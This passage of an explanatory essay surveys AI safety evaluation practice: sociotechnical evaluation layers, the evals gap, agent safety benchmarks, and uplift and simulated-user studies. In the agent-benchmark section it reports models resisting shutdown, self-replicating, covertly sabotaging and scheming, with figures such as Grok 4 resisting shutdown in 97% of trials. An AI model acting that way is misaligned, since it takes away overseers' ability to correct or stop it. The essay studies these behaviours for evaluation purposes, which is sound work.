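The omission affects what the survey could find. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from April 2023, used text-based games to measure whether agents (AI systems that can take actions as well as answer questions) behave unethically in pursuit of a high score. The benchmark falls within the survey's dates but doesn't fit well under any of the six headings.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models, uses the similar term "evals gap" differently. In *The Evals Gap* (2024), it means the difference between the safety tests that exist and those needed to support major decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have committed to basing certain safeguards and release decisions on test results, and the EU's AI Act also relies on evaluations. Apollo Research considers the available tests too few and not good enough for this purpose. Most can only spot-check a risk, and a good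 set can take a small team months to build.

By this standard, a risk could have dozens of tests and still be poorly covered. The gap could also widen while the number of tests grows, because more capable models can do more things that need testing. Apollo Research bases its claim about low coverage on conversations with people in the field and gives no count. It also builds evaluations, so it could benefit from the extra funding it recommends.

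*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) identifies 40 safety benchmarks for agents published between April 2023 and March 2026. Six of these, all from 2025 or 2026, are mainly about autonomy and control, covering behaviour such as self-replication, covert sabotage and resistance to shutdown. If Rauh et al. had included a category for loss of control in their 2024 survey, it would probably have been almost empty, revealing a gap that researchers have only recently begun to fill.

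Most of the 40 benchmarks test how the agent handles outside pressure, such as a malicious user or instructions hidden in a web page. Only the six on autonomy and control test the agent's own tendencies. In one of these, Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of trials. Results can depend heavily on the set-up. In another of the six, for example, removing a single tool reduced the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. All six run in artificial test environments, and five don't measure whether the agent remains useful, so an agent that did nothing could score well on those.

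Li and colleagues also warn that having many benchmarks for a risk often makes the testing look more thorough than it is. When they compared twelve models on four agent benchmarks, they found no sign that the rankings agreed. A good result on one is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do on the others. This does not prove that any of the benchmarks is faulty, because the four covered three different kinds of risk.

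In the preprint, Weidinger and colleagues reply to the complaint about frontier risks. They note that research on present harms and research on extreme future risks developed in separate communities, and argue that a sociotechnical framework can serve both. They write that a risk such as bias takes new forms as systems become more capable but remains the same underlying risk.

The framework's three layers work well for tests of AI agents. Testing whether an agent resists shutdown belongs to the capability layer, and testing whether its human supervisors notice belongs to the human interaction layer. The six risk areas, which determine what the survey counted, work less well. An agent that sabotages its operator's work doesn't fit under bias, misinformation or fraud, so a framework that serves both communities would need a separate heading for it.

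## Tests that leave out people and society

Most safety evaluations in 2023 tested an AI system by itself. When Weidinger and Isaac announced the 2023 preprint, they reported that 85.6% of the evaluations in its survey were of this kind (the capability layer), while 9.1% looked at the people who use AI systems (the human interaction layer) and 5.3% looked at the society around those systems (the systemic impact layer).

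The closest figures for the 2024 survey come from *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). That paper cites the survey as finding that less than 6% of evaluations covered human interaction and less than 10% covered broader context. The preprint has these two layers in the opposite order, and the 2025 paper doesn't explain the difference. Someone may have swapped the labels, since the preprint's figures would then fit. Either way, about 85% of the evaluations covered neither people nor society.

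Rauh and colleagues found that tests in context were more common for socioeconomic harms and human autonomy, two of the three areas with the fewest tests overall. A risk could therefore have many tests but almost none that involved people.

### Harm without a faulty part

Weidinger and colleagues base their case for testing in context on system safety engineering, particularly Nancy Leveson's work. Older safety methods came from industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly controlled processes. Engineers checked how each component or step could fail separately and judged the whole system by the combined results. This is reasonable when the parts interact in a few fixed ways, but an accident can happen even though every part works as designed when people and software can interact in many ways.

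Studying how people use AI can also improve automated tests. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues give the example of AI-written code, which may work, and so pass a benchmark, even though the programmers who use it often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. A developer who saw this happen in real use could add a test of how readable the code is.

Capability tests are still necessary, and Rauh and colleagues call them a core part of safety evaluation. If a model can't give working instructions for a weapon, evaluators can rule out that harm without studying its users. Context matters more once the model has the capability, because evaluators then need to know what people will do with it. Without context, evaluators can also test only for harms someone has already thought of, and they have little basis for deciding what score is good enough.

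### The example of misinformation

Weidinger and colleagues use the risk of misinformation to show how the three layers fit together. The fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread in May 2023, illustrates their scheme.

At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often a system's output is false and how realistic it looks. For text, they can check statements against Wikipedia or use TruthfulQA, a benchmark for false answers that models learn by imitating human writing. Pictures are harder to check because there are few reference collections. Automated scores measure how closely generated images resemble real ones, but at least one widely used score matches human judgements of quality poorly. A capability test could have shown that an image generator could produce a realistic explosion, but not whether anyone would believe the picture. Some false outputs, such as a video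 of a cat scuba diving, would mislead very few people.

At the human interaction layer, researchers study what people believe. They ask people to tell real material from generated material, or measure their opinions before and after they see generated material. Several studies found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than misinformation written by humans. Such experiments can also reveal side effects of a safeguard that no test of the model alone could detect. For example, when some false items carry a warning label, people may become more inclined to believe the items without one. But these experiments can't show how far a false picture will spread, or whether a newsroom will check it before publishing.

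The false news reports and the brief fall in the stock market that followed the Pentagon picture were systemic effects. Researchers can study such effects by tracking what a nationally representative sample of people reads and watches, or by following public trust in the media over time. They can also compare places with different access to an AI system, as one group did to find out whether people were posting less on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The cause is the hardest thing to establish, since trust in the media can fall for many reasons. The effects also take time to appear, so researchers can measure them only after the system is in use.

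One layer of evaluation is not enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one model makes a false claim in 2% of its replies and users believe 90% of these claims, while another makes a false claim in 10% of its replies and users believe 15%. The first model would score better on a factuality benchmark, but its users would end up with more false beliefs, 18 per 1,000 replies compared with 15. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to integrate the results from all three layers, but they give no rule for doing so when the results conflict.

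### Why tests in context are rare

Rauh and colleagues suggest that tests leave out people and society partly because model announcements focus on capability tests, and partly out of habit. AI practitioners know automated benchmarks well and prefer them, and many people in machine learning assume they can evaluate a system without considering where it will be used.

Limited access is another cause. Outsiders can send questions to a commercial model, but they usually can't inspect its training data or filters, which explains why capability tests concentrate on outputs. Limited access explains the shortage of user studies less well, because anyone can recruit volunteers and watch them use a public chatbot. These studies are more likely scarce because they are expensive and because companies hold the records of everyday use.

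Some of the gap may also be due to tests that were run but not published. Companies often have staff and facilities for testing products on users. According to Weidinger and colleagues, they have done this testing mostly to develop products, and they rarely publish tests that concern risk.

### Methods from other fields

Rauh and colleagues argue that other disciplines already have the methods needed to close the context gap. Researchers in human-computer interaction run experiments on how people use software. Social scientists follow the same people for months or years, which could reveal a growing attachment to a chatbot. Economists can measure how productivity changes when a company introduces an AI tool in stages.

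Ethnographers, who spend long periods observing a group at work, can find problems that nobody thought to test for. Ethnographic research in one police force showed that a non-generative AI system had amplified unfair discrimination. Impact assessments examine likely or actual effects on an economy, an institution or the environment.

These methods require money and people. Rauh and colleagues suggest that large technology companies hire from more disciplines, that organisations offer seed funding, and that research teams form lasting partnerships with outside experts. They acknowledge that such collaborations have a considerable upfront cost.

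The claim that existing methods are enough seems too optimistic for malicious use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that researchers have used methods from human-computer interaction almost entirely for harmless tasks, such as writing or medical decisions. Experimenters can't ask volunteers to carry out a real attack, so they have to design a safe substitute task and show that it predicts performance on the dangerous one, which is a new problem.

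### Who should do the testing

Weidinger and colleagues divide the work according to who is best placed to do it:

- Developers of AI models have the main responsibility for capability tests, since they know most about what they are building.
- Companies that turn models into applications have the main responsibility for human interaction, because they can see how customers use the product.
- Governments, civic groups and other third parties are often best placed to study systemic impact, for which they may have specialist knowledge and public data.

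The division is not strict. A company that builds both the model and the application is responsible for both kinds of test, and independent auditors should test capabilities too. One reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers who run a safety test every week will start to improve their model's score on it. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want separate evaluators to keep some tests secret from developers.

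The scheme's weak point is that third parties have the main responsibility for studying effects on society, while application companies hold usage records that would be valuable for those studies. Unless companies share these records, third parties will have to rely on surveys and public statistics. The scheme could also give developers an excuse to treat harm to society as somebody else's job.

### Slow and late evidence

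Studies with people are expensive. Controlled experiments can identify causes but may not reflect real life. Observing real use is more realistic, though it rarely isolates causes. Small experiments also miss small effects, which can matter a great deal when millions of people use a system. Even a good pilot study can mislead, because an effect seen in one company may disappear once every company uses the same tool.

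Benchmarks can be expensive too. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues report that running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. But a developer can repeat a benchmark on each new version of a model, which few could do with a year-long study of users.

Timing is a more serious problem than cost. Weidinger and colleagues concede that assessments made after release come too late to guide a system's development or prevent the first harms. They relate this to Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to change as its effects become better known. Forecasts provide earlier evidence, but they are uncertain. For example, comparing a model's abilities with the tasks in a job shows which workers it might affect, but not whether they will become more productive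 or lose their jobs.

Evidence gathered after a product is in use can still prevent further harm. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues describe how a US database of suspected vaccine side effects helped reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17. Early trials are unlikely to catch such effects, so medicine relies on both trials and later monitoring.

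Rauh et al. propose linking early and late tests of AI. Evaluators would compare benchmark results with what happens after release and revise the benchmarks that predicted badly. If this worked, developers could use quick tests with more confidence and would not need a long study before every release.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Models had already outperformed experts on benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, which raised the fear that they could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, one of the best examples of a test in context, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory.

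The study was a randomised controlled trial, which assigned help from the models by chance so that the groups should otherwise be alike. Hong and colleagues registered their plans in advance, including a statistical plan filed before they knew who was in which group. The study also used independent adjudicators. The few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants.

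Help from the models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks, so a high benchmark score did not translate into a clear advantage for them. Hong and colleagues had noted that this might happen because novices may be unable to get expert-level answers from a model or to apply them during long, complicated work.

A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, so the result does not prove that the models were useless to novices. It is also weak evidence about current models, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and was published in February 2026, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Careful trials may always be somewhat out of date when they are published.

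### Measuring what a model adds

Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to run studies of this kind routinely. They propose to measure "harmful capability uplift", the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what search engines and other existing tools provide. They ran no trial themselves, but their method requires real people. One group works without AI, another works with it, and the model also attempts the task alone. The main measure is a ratio:

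uplift = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

A value of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a value of 2 means it doubles performance. The run without people shows whether participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

The ratio is easy to understand but can be misleading. If a model raises the success rate from 1% to 5%, the uplift is 5. If it raises the rate from 40% to 80%, the uplift is only 2, although far more people succeed. When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. In a small study, though, one lucky success could produce the same warning. Evaluators would need to report both success rates along with the ratio.

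Existing studies are too inconsistent to compare. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine, four of which don't include the number of participants. The uplift ratios they could obtain range from 0.94, in a study of 15 teams planning biological attacks, to 2.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. For an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic first reported a significant uplift of 2.1 for planning how to acquire a bioweapon, and later reported 1.5, which was not significant.

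Substitute tasks are another weakness. In the main text, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a safe task should explain at least 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, but their appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6% of it. A task with such a weak correlation would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

Because trials can take months, they also suggest predicting the uplift of new models from benchmark scores and running trials only for spot checks and worrying cases. This resembles the proposal to calibrate benchmarks against later evidence. Working out how much weight to give each benchmark would require many comparable trials, and nine inconsistent studies are far too few. In the biology trial, strong benchmark scores did not lead to a significant benefit, which is another reason for caution.

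### Simulated users

Another way to save time is to replace human participants with a model. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, as a teenager or an adult, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the transcripts. The benchmark has 809 measures, such as whether a model encourages a student to reason independently or discourages contact with other people.

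The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student asked for a thesis statement and an outline. Claude Sonnet 5 first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay. A single-question test would not have shown this change.

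These percentages do not show how often real users have such experiences, because the simulated user had instructions to push the model towards failure. Another concern is that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were also among the ten models tested, and Luna, the judge, came second on both overall measures. Human experts checked a sample, and their majority verdict matched Luna's in 83.3% of cases (kappa 0.67). This supports the scoring of the transcripts, but it can't show how the behaviour would affect a person.

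Despite its name, ImpactBench measures the behaviour of models, not their impact on humans, so it would belong to the capability layer in the survey's scheme. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that they cannot know the long-term consequences of the behaviour they found. Weidinger and colleagues hold that tests of human interaction always require human participants, and in 2023 they considered simulated participants too immature to support decisions about AI systems. Simulations have probably improved since then, but to show that they can replace human participants, researchers would have to compare simulated results with what happens to real users over weeks or months.

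### Systems without a single use

Nobody could test a general-purpose system in every context, even with unlimited money and time. A medical device has a stated purpose and a known group of patients, but people use the same chatbot for homework, legal advice and companionship.

Rauh and colleagues suggest starting from imagined uses of a system, with high-risk uses first. For each use, an evaluator maps the steps a person might take to reach a goal, such as finding out whether two medicines are safe together, and looks for places where harm could occur. This is practical, but it depends on guessing the uses correctly, so evaluators also have to monitor how people use the system after release. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues similarly propose concentrating on areas such as medicine, law, education and finance, or on the most vulnerable groups. They accept that any such choice neglects other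 uses.

An evaluation makes a system safer only if someone acts on the result. Rauh and colleagues write that organisations need to be able to delay or stop a release, or suspend a system already in use until they have fixed the problem. Weidinger and colleagues add that decision-makers must receive the results in time, and that evaluation teams should be separate from the developers.

Both papers leave the power to withdraw a system mainly with the organisation that deploys it, which may lose money by withdrawing it. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues describe a different model in car safety, where the US government set mandatory standards and created an agency to monitor vehicles. By the early 1980s, the agency's work had led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres.
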